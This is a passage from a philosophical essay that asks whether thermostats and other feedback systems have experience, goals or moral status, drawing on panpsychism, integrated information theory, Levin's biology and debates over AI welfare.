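Information in this sense exists wherever one thing affects another. Chalmers therefore had to restrict his principle or accept that experience is nearly everywhere, and he used a thermostat to explore the second option. He counted three information states in it, for heating, cooling and doing nothing. If an experience goes with each state, the thermostat has three different experiences with no further structure. He compared them to seeing all black, all white or all grey, but added that even this comparison makes them sound far too rich.

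Chalmers's main argument moves down a scale of complexity. Few people doubt that dogs have experience, and a mouse perceives the world much as we do, in less detail. Fish and slugs make fewer distinctions. Chalmers asked where on this scale experience should "wink out". If it stopped just above slugs, an animal with fairly complex perception would have no experience at all, which he thought unlikely. He found it more natural that experience gets simpler as perception does, until the simplest experience goes with something like a thermostat. He also thought it odd that adding one part to an unconscious system could make it conscious.

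This argument is less persuasive than it sounds. Water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid until it freezes at 0 °C. To someone who knew nothing about molecules, that temperature would seem as arbitrary as any other. We know so little about what produces experience that a cut-off might seem arbitrary to us even if there were a good reason for it.

Chalmers was better at showing that common reasons for dismissing the idea are bad. People say that a thermostat has no room for experience, that we understand it completely, or that anyone can build one without putting experience in. He replied that the same is true of brains. Nobody finds experience by looking inside a skull, a full account of the brain's processing wouldn't mention it, and parents produce children's brains without adding consciousness as a separate part. He also denied that a thermostat would be intelligent or able to think,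 and said it would have at most a "flash" of experience, without concepts.

Dan Lloyd had offered a small artificial neural network as a model of consciousness. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers looked for a requirement for consciousness that a thermostat clearly fails. Requiring the ability to report experiences would rule out cats, and requiring the ability to think about them might rule out dogs. Complexity doesn't settle the matter unless somebody can explain what the complexity has to do. The remaining requirements were little more than making distinctions and using them to control behaviour, which a thermostat does. But Chalmers insisted that calling a thermostat conscious wouldn't explain why its switching came with any experience.

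None of this depends on the thermostat's goal. If it were wired backwards, it would heat warm rooms and cool cold ones. It would no longer keep a room at 20 °C, but it would have the same three information states and, on Chalmers's proposal, the same number of experiences.

Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, answers his challenge to explain why a conscious thermostat is a crazy idea. She argues that if her own behaviour were only as flexible as a thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious, as we do with corpses. This can't be the whole answer, because people with locked-in syndrome, whom she mentions, may move less than a thermostat does and still be conscious. We have other evidence of their consciousness, including their human brains.

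Wilson also argues from evolution. Pain is useful to an animal that can move away from what hurts it, but would not help a coral fixed to the sea floor. She infers that natural selection probably produced experience, and that most things selection didn't produce probably lack it. She also raises an objection to this argument. Weight is useful to animals too, since it keeps them on the ground, but everything with mass has weight, and selection only adjusted how much elephants and mice weigh. A panpsychist can say that selection likewise shaped the experience of animals without creating experience.

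### What physics leaves out

The best-known argument for panpsychism starts from physics. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell pointed out that physicists describe matter by what it does. They know an electron's mass from how it resists acceleration, and its charge from how it attracts and repels other particles. This leaves open what the electron is apart from its effects. On this view, our own brains are the only matter we know in another way, because we have the experiences that go with them. Panpsychists propose that the inner nature of other matter is of the same general kind. Philip Goff, one of the view's main defenders, argues that this is the simplest hypothesis because it doesn't add an unknown kind of inner nature to the one we already know.

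Galen Strawson adds an argument about emergence, the appearance of something new when parts come together. As Wilson explains it, we can understand how cold turns water vapour into six-pointed snowflakes, and how the movements of individual birds make up the movement of a flock. Strawson thinks something about the parts must always make the result intelligible in this way. He can't see how parts without experience could make experience intelligible, so he concludes that the parts already have some experience. But he denies that everyday lifeless objects, such as thermostats, have experience as wholes.

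Both arguments have a gap. Even if physics leaves out the inner nature of matter, that nature might be something we have no concept of. Chalmers allowed for this, and suggested that simple systems might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which would not be experiences but could combine to form them. Strawson's argument depends on what we can currently understand. An embryo's development once seemed unintelligible without a special life-force, but biologists later found they did not need one.

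The main objection to panpsychism is that nobody knows how small experiences could combine into a large one. William James illustrated the problem in 1890 with twelve men, each thinking of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. If every particle in a brain has a tiny experience, it is unclear why that would produce one person who sees a whole room. Panpsychists wanted to avoid an unexplained step from matter to experience, but they still have to explain how separate experiences become one.

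Chalmers suggested that a complex experience need not be a sum of simpler ones. That would avoid James's problem but weaken the reason for attributing experience to particles, since their experiences would no longer explain ours.

### A theory that requires feedback

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes a rule for when many parts have a single experience. Roughly, the parts must affect one another in a way that we can't explain by treating them separately. To measure this, a researcher works out how the system's present state constrains its earlier and later states, then calculates how much of that constraint would be lost if certain connections were cut. The loss from the least damaging cut is called φ (phi). If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience.

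In a feedforward system, signals travel in one direction, like a falling row of dominoes. The first unit receives no signals from the others, so cutting it off from their signals changes nothing, and φ is always zero. But a feedforward system can behave exactly like one with feedback.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The first network has four units, each at +1 or −1. At every step, each unit takes the product of the other three units' values, but sometimes gets the sign wrong. The four units are right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is unit 1's value, and the output is its value two steps later. Over two steps, the starting values of the other three units each enter the calculation twice and cancel out, while unit 1's enters three times and remains. The output therefore matches the input unless the units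 make an odd number of relevant errors, so it matches about 57.8% of the time.

The second network is a chain. Its first unit is a random coin, the second copies the first and the third copies the second, each copy being right with probability 0.697. After two steps, the third unit matches the original input if both copies were right or both were wrong:

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578

Nobody could distinguish the two networks by comparing inputs with outputs. But φ is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second.

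*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) makes the same point with three devices that open a gate after counting eight coins. Two have feedback, though the theory assigns them very different amounts of structured information. The third is feedforward, so according to the theory it can't be conscious. *Consciousness* (2014) applies the claim to a feedforward network that reproduces a human brain's behaviour for a limited time. Such a network would generally need many more units, and it would be a "perfect" zombie, acting like a person without feeling anything.

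*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) matches a system that has feedback with a feedforward one that has exactly the same number of states. Both perform the same computation and need the same amount of memory, so in these cases feedback can't matter on the grounds that it lets a system do the same work with fewer parts. Supporters of integrated information theory can accept this, because they think experience depends on how the parts affect one another. But then no difference in what the two systems do could show that they are right.

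The theory also has an awkward result for thermostats. In a simple one, the sensor affects the comparison and the comparison affects the switch, but the switch affects the sensor only through the heater and the air in the room. So the thermostat by itself is feedforward and has a φ of zero, although it's the usual example of a feedback device. The system includes the feedback loop only if we count the heater and the room as parts of it.

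Some thermostats do have an internal loop. One that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C must record whether the heater is running, because at 20 °C its next state depends on its present one. The theory may therefore treat two thermostats differently even if they keep their rooms equally warm.

### The argument for neutrality

These theories disagree about what feels anything, but not about what the thermostat will do when somebody opens a window. This is the basis of an argument that goal language can be neutral between them:

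1. Whether a system has a goal depends on how it responds to disturbances, whether or not it feels anything.
2. Panpsychists and their opponents expect the same responses.
3. So evidence that a system has a goal doesn't change the odds that panpsychism is true.

The first premise relies on the definition by disturbance from the previous section, and philosophers who make experience part of having a goal will reject it. For everyone else, the second premise matters more. A panpsychist who follows Russell accepts all the equations of physics and adds a claim about what the things they describe are like in themselves, so the panpsychist and the opponent calculate the same room temperature.

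Bayes' rule shows why the conclusion follows. Suppose a woman thinks panpsychism has a 10% chance of being true. She opens a window, and the thermostat brings the room back to its earlier temperature. She would have expected this with probability 0.95 if panpsychism were true, and also with probability 0.95 if it were false. The new probability of panpsychism is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.10

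As in the frog example, the result is equally likely whether or not panpsychism is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Observing a thousand more open windows, or a thousand flatworms that regrew their heads, wouldn't change them either. If panpsychism had made the result twice as likely, a single observation would have raised her probability for panpsychism from 10% to about 18%.

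Whether a system has a goal also doesn't depend on whether panpsychism is true. If someone proved panpsychism, the thermostat's set point would still be 20 °C, and a clock would still have no goal.

Some panpsychists might reject the second premise. If they thought that experience pushes matter around in ways that physics leaves out, they would expect some things to behave differently from what physics predicts, and experimenters could look for the difference. But a panpsychist can hold that experience has effects without expecting any such difference. On Russell's view, experience has effects because it is the inner nature of whatever physicists already describe as a cause, so physics doesn't need another force.

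### When goal evidence does count

Whether panpsychism is true is a separate question from whether a particular device has experience. Evidence about a device's goals can be relevant to the second question for anyone who already accepts a theory that connects experience with how a system works.

Suppose an engineer accepts that experience requires feedback inside a system and is testing a sealed box. She thinks there's a 10% chance that it contains the right kind of loop, and for simplicity she assumes that any such loop brings experience with it. With the loop, the box would correct for the disturbances in her tests with probability 0.9. Without it, the probability would be 0.3. The box passes, so the chance that it contains the loop becomes

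(0.9 × 0.10) / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 0.25

Her estimate of the chance that the box has experience also rises from 10% to 25%. If she is only half convinced of the theory, and would stay at 10% without it, her estimate rises to 17.5%. The tests haven't made the theory more likely, though. They also aren't a good substitute for opening the box, since a feedforward device might have passed them too.

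The exception extends beyond integrated information theory. In *My talk on consciousness at the Science of Consciousness 2023*, Levin argued that people who judge whether others are conscious by what they are made of and how they behave should apply the same standards to the rest of the body. He described tadpoles whose faces his group had scrambled, with the eyes on the back of the head and the jaws off to one side. The tadpoles still became largely normal frogs because the organs moved along unusual paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and stopped in roughly the right places.

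This is much better evidence of a goal than a sequence that always runs the same way. Someone who considers this kind of correction a sign of experience should now take the possibility of experience in a tadpole's tissues more seriously, but someone who thinks experience needs a brain should not. The tadpoles don't help to decide which view is right. Wilson also uses behaviour as evidence, and reaches a different conclusion about thermostats.

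None of this makes the framework less neutral. Geologists can map iron deposits without taking a position on whether iron has feelings, and their map stays neutral even if someone who believes that only iron has feelings uses it to work out where feelings occur.

### Neutrality and agnosticism

A framework is methodologically neutral if its claims don't depend on any answer to the hard problem, whereas a person is agnostic if they suspend judgement about the answer. A convinced panpsychist can therefore use a neutral account of goals to repair thermostats, and an agnostic can calculate φ for a network even though the theory behind φ isn't neutral.

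An engineer can use neutral language about panpsychism without being agnostic about it, so agnosticism needs its own arguments. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that every developed theory of how minds fit into the world is both bizarre and doubtful. Panpsychists attribute experience to electrons. Dualists, who think the mind isn't physical, have to explain how it moves a body, or why it seems to. Schwitzgebel has argued that even materialists, who think everything is physical, should probably accept that the United States is conscious, since its people exchange information and respond to the world together in complicated ways.

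If every option offends common sense, we can't use common sense to choose between them. Experiments don't give us a clear way to choose either, because supporters of each theory can usually accommodate the results. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks it reasonable not to dismiss strange possibilities entirely. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the idea of a conscious thermostat just because it sounds ridiculous. But it isn't a reason to think the thermostat is probably conscious, and an agnostic can consider some answers much less likely than others.

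Tom McClelland argues for agnosticism about AI consciousness because the evidence is limited. He thinks any verdict on whether a machine is conscious should rest on scientific evidence, which researchers have gathered by studying people and other animals. They can find out which brain processes accompany experience. But a computer might share the organisation of some of those processes without sharing the biology, and the evidence doesn't show which of the two matters. McClelland thinks that both the people who rule out conscious machines and those who expect them go beyond the evidence. If he is right about computers, it's hard to see how the same evidence could settle whether thermostats are conscious.

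Other philosophers think we can decide whether panpsychism is true. Strawson and Goff find the arguments for it good enough to accept it, while Wilson rejects it for lifeless things on biological evidence. Chalmers has been more hesitant. In 1996 he called the issue "very much open" and was far more confident in his form of dualism. Wilson reports that he later came to prefer idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, but Closer To Truth's *Chalmers’s Panpsychism* describes him as favouring panpsychism without fully committing to it.

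Illusionists, including Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, reject the question in its usual form. They think experience, as the hard problem describes it, doesn't exist. In their view, brains represent their own activity in a simplified way, which makes people believe they have nonphysical inner qualities. If they are right, panpsychism is false, because it attributes to electrons something that not even people have. A thermostat wouldn't have the illusion, since it doesn't represent its own states.

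Many people find this impossible to accept, because seeming to be in pain already appears to be an experience. An illusionist can answer that a belief isn't true just because it's hard to doubt. An agnostic might add illusionism to Schwitzgebel's list of bizarre theories and continue to suspend judgement. But an illusionist can call 20 °C the thermostat's goal for the same reasons a panpsychist can.

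### Levin's framework and Levin's opinions

Levin is a useful test of this distinction because he has definite opinions about consciousness. Levin and Resnik deny that they are defending panpsychism, and their 2026 paper also sets aside the hard problem. They believe that experience emerges "at some point" as intelligence increases, but say they have no clear view of how or why.

Yet consciousness is one of the 26 features on Levin and Resnik's list of what makes an agent intelligent, and they define it as first-person awareness of experiences such as pain and hunger. This item isn't neutral, because if two octopuses behaved identically in every experiment but only one had experience, that one would have an extra mark of intelligence on the list, even though Levin and Resnik want experiments to decide how intelligent a system is.

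They could fix this by replacing the item with something observable, such as whether an animal guards a wound or gives up food to avoid a shock. Their claims about flatworms and frogs would stay the same, because none depends on the item. They already say that a tissue can store a representation of what to build without being conscious of it.

Levin had gone further in his 2022 paper on TAME, where he tied sentience to goal-directed activity. He inferred that systems such as tissues, which pursue goals in the space of possible body shapes, should have at least a minimal degree of consciousness. A person would then be a patchwork of many consciousnesses, only one of which can usually talk about itself. He also suggested that consciousness might never fall to zero, because particles seem to have a tiny amount of goal-directedness.

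His evidence about particles includes the principle of least action, which lets physicists work out a particle's path by comparing it with other possible paths. But the principle also applies to a marble rolling down the side of a bowl. If following it is enough to have a goal, the marble has one too, and most of the work of distinguishing marbles from thermostats was unnecessary.

Levin also points out in the 2022 paper that general anaesthetics block gap junctions, as octanol does in his flatworm experiments. In people, anaesthetics remove consciousness while leaving the individual cells healthy. This suggests that communication between cells matters both for human consciousness and for the shape of a worm. It doesn't show that the worm's tissues have experience, because two processes can depend on the same mechanism without both involving experience.

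Levin also called TAME "definitely incompatible" with the idea that consciousness stops at a sharp line. Taken literally, this conflicts with integrated information theory, in which every feedforward system has a φ of exactly zero. Elsewhere in the paper he was more cautious, treating continuity as the default assumption and allowing that researchers might discover a sharp transition. He also wrote that biologists can explore his hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting the "minds everywhere" part of TAME, and that the framework's practical use doesn't depend on his speculations about consciousness.

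That seems right. An illusionist who repeated the first octanol experiment should expect as many two-headed worms as Levin would. A different result would count against the biology but wouldn't help answer the question of consciousness.

Levin's more recent statements are bolder. According to Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary he verified on 3 July 2026, he thinks cognition extends at least as far down as chemical networks, and that consciousness "likely does as well". In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he writes that consciousness "goes all the way down, and has causal efficacy". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that experience emerges at some point, unless that point is at the very bottom. That claim comes from a paper with two authors, so its wording may not be exactly what Levin would have chosen alone.

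He adds in the same piece that he makes no strong claims about consciousness, because the question doesn't yet closely affect his group's experiments. His opinions may still influence which experiments he tries, since someone who suspects that tissues have minds is more likely to try training them. But the results don't depend on that suspicion. Michael Faraday's religious belief in the unity of nature probably encouraged him to look for links between electricity, magnetism and light, but people who don't share that belief can repeat his experiments.

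One part of Levin's current thinking could eventually end the framework's neutrality. He proposes that non-physical patterns, somewhat like mathematical truths, influence what bodies do, and that consciousness is the view from these patterns into the physical world. He wants to measure how much form and ability living things and simple programs have beyond what the effort of evolution or an engineer accounts for. If he found cells doing something the laws of physics ruled out, he and a materialist would have expected different behaviour, and the second premise of the argument for neutrality would fail for them. Finding a surprisingly capable tissue wouldn't be enough, because a materialist can also use mathematics to explain what physical things do.

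## Do goals without experience give a system interests?

When someone throws away a thermostat, it stops controlling the temperature. An engineer can describe this completely without deciding whether the thermostat ever felt anything. But someone who asks whether this harmed the thermostat may have to decide, because many philosophers think that only things with experience can be harmed.

A system has interests, or a good of its own, if things can go better or worse for it. It has moral status if people ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. A rule that protects trees because walkers enjoy them gives the trees no moral status. Someone who claims that a thermostat's goal creates a duty not to throw it away has to argue that goals give it interests and that those interests matter morally. Philosophers have argued against both claims.

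### Taylor's centres of life

Biocentrists think that all living things have moral status. Paul Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper) gave the best-known argument for this in *Respect for Nature* (1986). Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* quotes his description of an organism as a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life". A tree grows toward the light and heals its bark, so we can judge that sunlight is good for it and acid is bad, whether or not anybody likes trees. The lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* give the example of a bulldozer crushing a tree's roots, which harms the tree without causing it pain.

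Critics ask how anyone can harm a plant if nothing matters to it. Taylor answers by distinguishing two meanings of "interest". Rain is in a tree's interest even though the tree doesn't want anything and so takes no interest in rain.

Taylor held that only things with a good of their own can have moral status, so he excluded stones, species and ecosystems. He argued that organisms have moral status because humans are newcomers who depend on other living things and have no impartial reason to rank themselves above them. Doing mathematics, for example, is worth more than climbing trees in a human life but not in a monkey's. He concluded that all organisms have equal inherent worth. Gene Spitler objected that killing a wildflower would then be as bad as killing a person. *In Defense of Biocentrism* (Taylor 1983) answers this and three other objections and maintains that Taylor's outlook is reasonable.

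If goal-directedness gives a tree a good of its own, it seems to give one to a guided missile and a thermostat too, since they also pursue goals. Taylor replied that a machine's goals, unlike a living thing's, are derived from someone else's. When we say that a car needs oil, for example, the need is really the owner's.

### A welfare for corkscrews

According to Moosavi, John Basl and Ronald Sandler concluded in 2013 that a goal can be a system's own even if it is "derivative" in either of two senses. The first is that the machine exists to serve somebody else. Breaking a sheep's legs is bad for the sheep even though farmers breed sheep for their own use. The second is that we can't explain the machine's goals without mentioning another person's intentions. A child's ambitions still belong to the child even if the parents influenced them.

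On one view, the welfare of insentient organisms is based on selection, which is also one proposed source of goals. In Basl's 2019 version, something is good for such an organism if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and the organism has whatever ends selection favoured in its ancestors. Selection favoured survival and reproduction in the ancestors of weeds, so weedkiller is bad for weeds. Basl also needed a theory on which welfare doesn't depend only on mental states. He argued for one that resembles Aristotle's, on which a man without true friends is worse off even if he never finds out.

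But people select things too. *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Dunnington's review of Basl's book of the same name, mentions Basl's examples of corkscrews and computers. A corkscrew has a spiral because designers chose a shape that pulls out corks. If only natural selection counted, organisms would have no ends if God had designed them, which would be odd. So a shop-bought thermostat has a welfare, and a corroded sensor is bad for it. The thermostat that a storm assembled has none, because nobody selected its parts.

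Other critics of biocentrism treat this result as a refutation. Basl accepts that corkscrews have a welfare but concludes that having a welfare isn't enough for moral status, because otherwise we would have duties to corkscrews. He therefore denies moral status to insentient organisms as well.

Basl supports this with a thought experiment about the last woman on Earth, who is deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies. She doesn't seem to have any duty to spare them. Moosavi objects that she might have no duty because the machines have no interests. In 2014 Basl had argued instead that machines' interests needn't worry us because our psychological interests always come first. But it isn't clear why a person's weakest whim should outweigh everything that is good for a machine. Moosavi is right that Basl hasn't explained why these interests don't count. The plumber doesn't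 need to settle this, though, because throwing the thermostat away is acceptable on either explanation.

### Replies from biocentrists

Gary Varner answered that only natural selection gives a thing interests. This criterion excludes thermostats, but it also excludes bacteria that biologists design from scratch. It may include some clay crystals, whose replication seems to meet the conditions for natural selection.

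Another reply appeals to self-maintenance, which seemed the better guide to whether a bacterium's goals are its own. However, a process can keep itself going even if nothing benefits from its continuing. Moosavi describes Justin Garson's example of panic disorder. After an attack, a person watches anxiously for signs of another and avoids the place where it happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that her fears were false. The parts of the disorder help maintain it, but nobody thinks a cure harms the disorder.

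Moosavi's own proposal starts from the idea that saying a heart is for pumping blood assumes the pumping is good for something, here the animal rather than the heart. A thermostat's switching is for the benefit of the people in the house. A tree's roots would still be for absorbing water if no person or animal gained from it, so the beneficiary must be the tree. A Merino sheep grows long wool for our benefit, but its legs and heart work for its own.

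This is the most convincing of these replies because it treats a designed bacterium like any other bacterium and still excludes the thermostat. But it depends on a disputed theory that biologists are already making claims about value when they describe functions, and Moosavi admits that the argument fails without that theory.

It also separates interests from goals in the engineer's sense. Moosavi thinks that an artefact that came into existence without us would have no ends, but the storm-built thermostat corrects the scrapyard's temperature. Both claims can be true if Moosavi's "end" includes a benefit and the engineer's "goal" doesn't. In that case, we can show that a thermostat has a goal by opening windows and warming its sensor, but this doesn't show that it has interests.

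Dunnington suggests that biocentrists could also base the moral status of plants on something other than their welfare. He adds that a biocentrist who believes in God could hold that only things God selected for a purpose have a welfare, which would leave out the corkscrew.

### Sentience

Sentientists, most famously Peter Singer, hold that only sentient beings have interests that count. On their view, a tree can grow well or badly, but this does not benefit or harm the tree, just as rust does not harm a knife.

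"Sentient" sometimes means having any experience at all, and sometimes having experiences that feel good or bad. If panpsychism or Chalmers's proposal about information is true, a thermostat might be sentient in the first sense but not the second. Nothing in Chalmers's description of a thermostat's possible experiences makes any of them unpleasant. If harm requires an unpleasant experience or the loss of a pleasant one, the plumber might not have harmed the thermostat even if it was conscious.

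Sentientism is appealing because it explains why a kick matters to a dog and not to a football. But a sentientist cannot stay neutral when deciding whether a particular system has moral status, because they have to know, or at least guess, whether it feels anything.

### Desires without feelings

Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare may avoid this, because they hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels any different. An explorer who wants her sister to recover from an illness gets what she wants if the sister recovers, even if the explorer never hears about it. If satisfying a desire doesn't have to feel like anything, perhaps having the desire doesn't either.

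A set point alone is a poor example of a desire. With simple feedback and 0 °C outside, the heated room described earlier settles at 18 °C although the dial is set to 20 °C. If that gap made the thermostat worse off, it would be worse off all winter. The householder could close the gap by turning the dial down to 0 °C, so that the heater never ran, but it's hard to see how this would benefit the thermostat. The economy thermostat shows that a device can have preferences in the sense of consistent choices, but that doesn't make satisfying them good for the device.

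Desire theorists have reasons to exclude some human desires. A man who feels compelled to check his front door for the tenth time may gain nothing by doing so. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many theorists therefore count only "genuine" desires, and adds that genuine desires might have to be connected to experience. If so, a system without experience would have no welfare on these theories either.

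In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer rejects sentientism more directly. He argues that if materialism is true, experience probably has no special moral importance. One reason is that introspection may mislead us about how much experience matters. Much of our evidence that it matters is that pain seems plainly bad when we attend to it, but some materialists think introspection already misleads us about what experience is. Another reason is that if experience is just a kind of physical process, there may be no fact about whether a slightly different process in an octopus counts as the same kind, and it would be strange for the octopus's moral status to depend on where we drew the line.

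Kammerer has suggested basing ethics on desires instead. But desires have unclear boundaries too, and our own may seem important to us mainly because of how they feel. Leonard Dung defended sentientism against the original argument, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). Levy takes a similar position to Kammerer's in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (2020), arguing that mental states which may involve no experience can account for much of an animal's moral standing. Kammerer's argument assumes that materialism is true, so it isn't neutral about the hard problem.

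Some philosophers apply these theories to AI. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that many theories of mental states, combined with leading theories of welfare, imply that certain existing systems have wellbeing, though they don't claim to have proved that any does. Their case depends on "language agents", programs built around a language model, having beliefs and desires. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* replies that the leading versions of the welfare theories don't imply that these systems have wellbeing, and Veit argues in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that welfare requires sentience. In 2024, Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that AI systems might come to matter morally through consciousness or through "robust" agency, which takes much more than feedback, and that there is a realistic possibility that some will have one or both in the near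 future. Experimenters have also started to test language models for preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) assumes that satisfying a system's preferences is connected with its welfare, which is part of what the philosophers dispute.

The table shows what each view asks for in addition to a feedback loop.

| View | What a system needs besides feedback | An ordinary thermostat |
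| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor | Life, and goals that don't derive from anyone else's | No good of its own |
| Basl | A history of selection for a welfare, and something more for moral status | A welfare, but no moral status |
| Moosavi | Functions that don't depend on benefits to anyone outside it | No interests |
| Sentientism | Experience, and on some versions pleasure or pain | No interests that count, unless it is sentient |
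| Desire satisfaction | Desires, and on some versions genuine ones | No welfare, unless a set point is a desire |
| Kammerer | Probably desires, whether or not it feels them | No moral status, unless a set point is a desire |

### Acting without knowing

We have to decide how to treat a system even when we don't know whether it has experience. A cautious sentientist might ask for evidence of sentience before giving the system any weight. An ordinary thermostat gives no good evidence of sentience, so on this view we can throw it away. But evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. If Pflüger was right that a frog can feel with only its spinal cord, students who repeated his experiment were hurting frogs that Huxley would have said felt nothing.

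Another policy is to multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability. Suppose that a thermostat has one chance in a million of being sentient and that, if it is, throwing it away is a thousandth as bad as kicking a dog. The expected harm is then a billionth of that of kicking a dog. This is negligible for one thermostat, but the expected harm of throwing away a billion equals that of kicking one dog, and people who start with different guesses will get very different totals. The problem is more serious for insects, which are numerous and much more likely to be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, observe that more scientists now see a real possibility that insects are sentient and that AI systems will be in the near future.

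The calculation for the thermostat also leaves out whether anything it feels is pleasant or unpleasant. If it feels something, the plumber may be ending a faint pleasure or a faint pain. If these are equally likely and equally strong, the expected harm is zero. On a theory like Solms's, in which falling behind on a need feels bad, the set point would at least suggest that a cold room is unpleasant for the thermostat. So if we have some other reason to think that a system feels anything, its goals may help us guess what would be good or bad for it.

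A third policy treats rich agency as enough for moral status, whether or not the agent has experience. This policy needs a fairly high threshold for agency. Levin and Resnik call any system that can promote its goals an agent, which would include the ordinary thermostat, and the thermostat that learns when to start heating could pass Butlin's stricter test. If the policy requires beliefs, desires and the ability to revise plans for reasons, neither thermostat qualifies.

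All three policies therefore allow the plumber to throw away an ordinary thermostat. They differ on a system that makes plans and changes its mind for reasons but gives no good evidence of feeling anything. The first policy gives it no weight, and the second gives it as much as the probability of experience supports. The third gives it moral status whether or not it has experience. A sentientist would reject this third policy, even though it sounds neutral, because it assumes that a system can matter morally without feeling anything.
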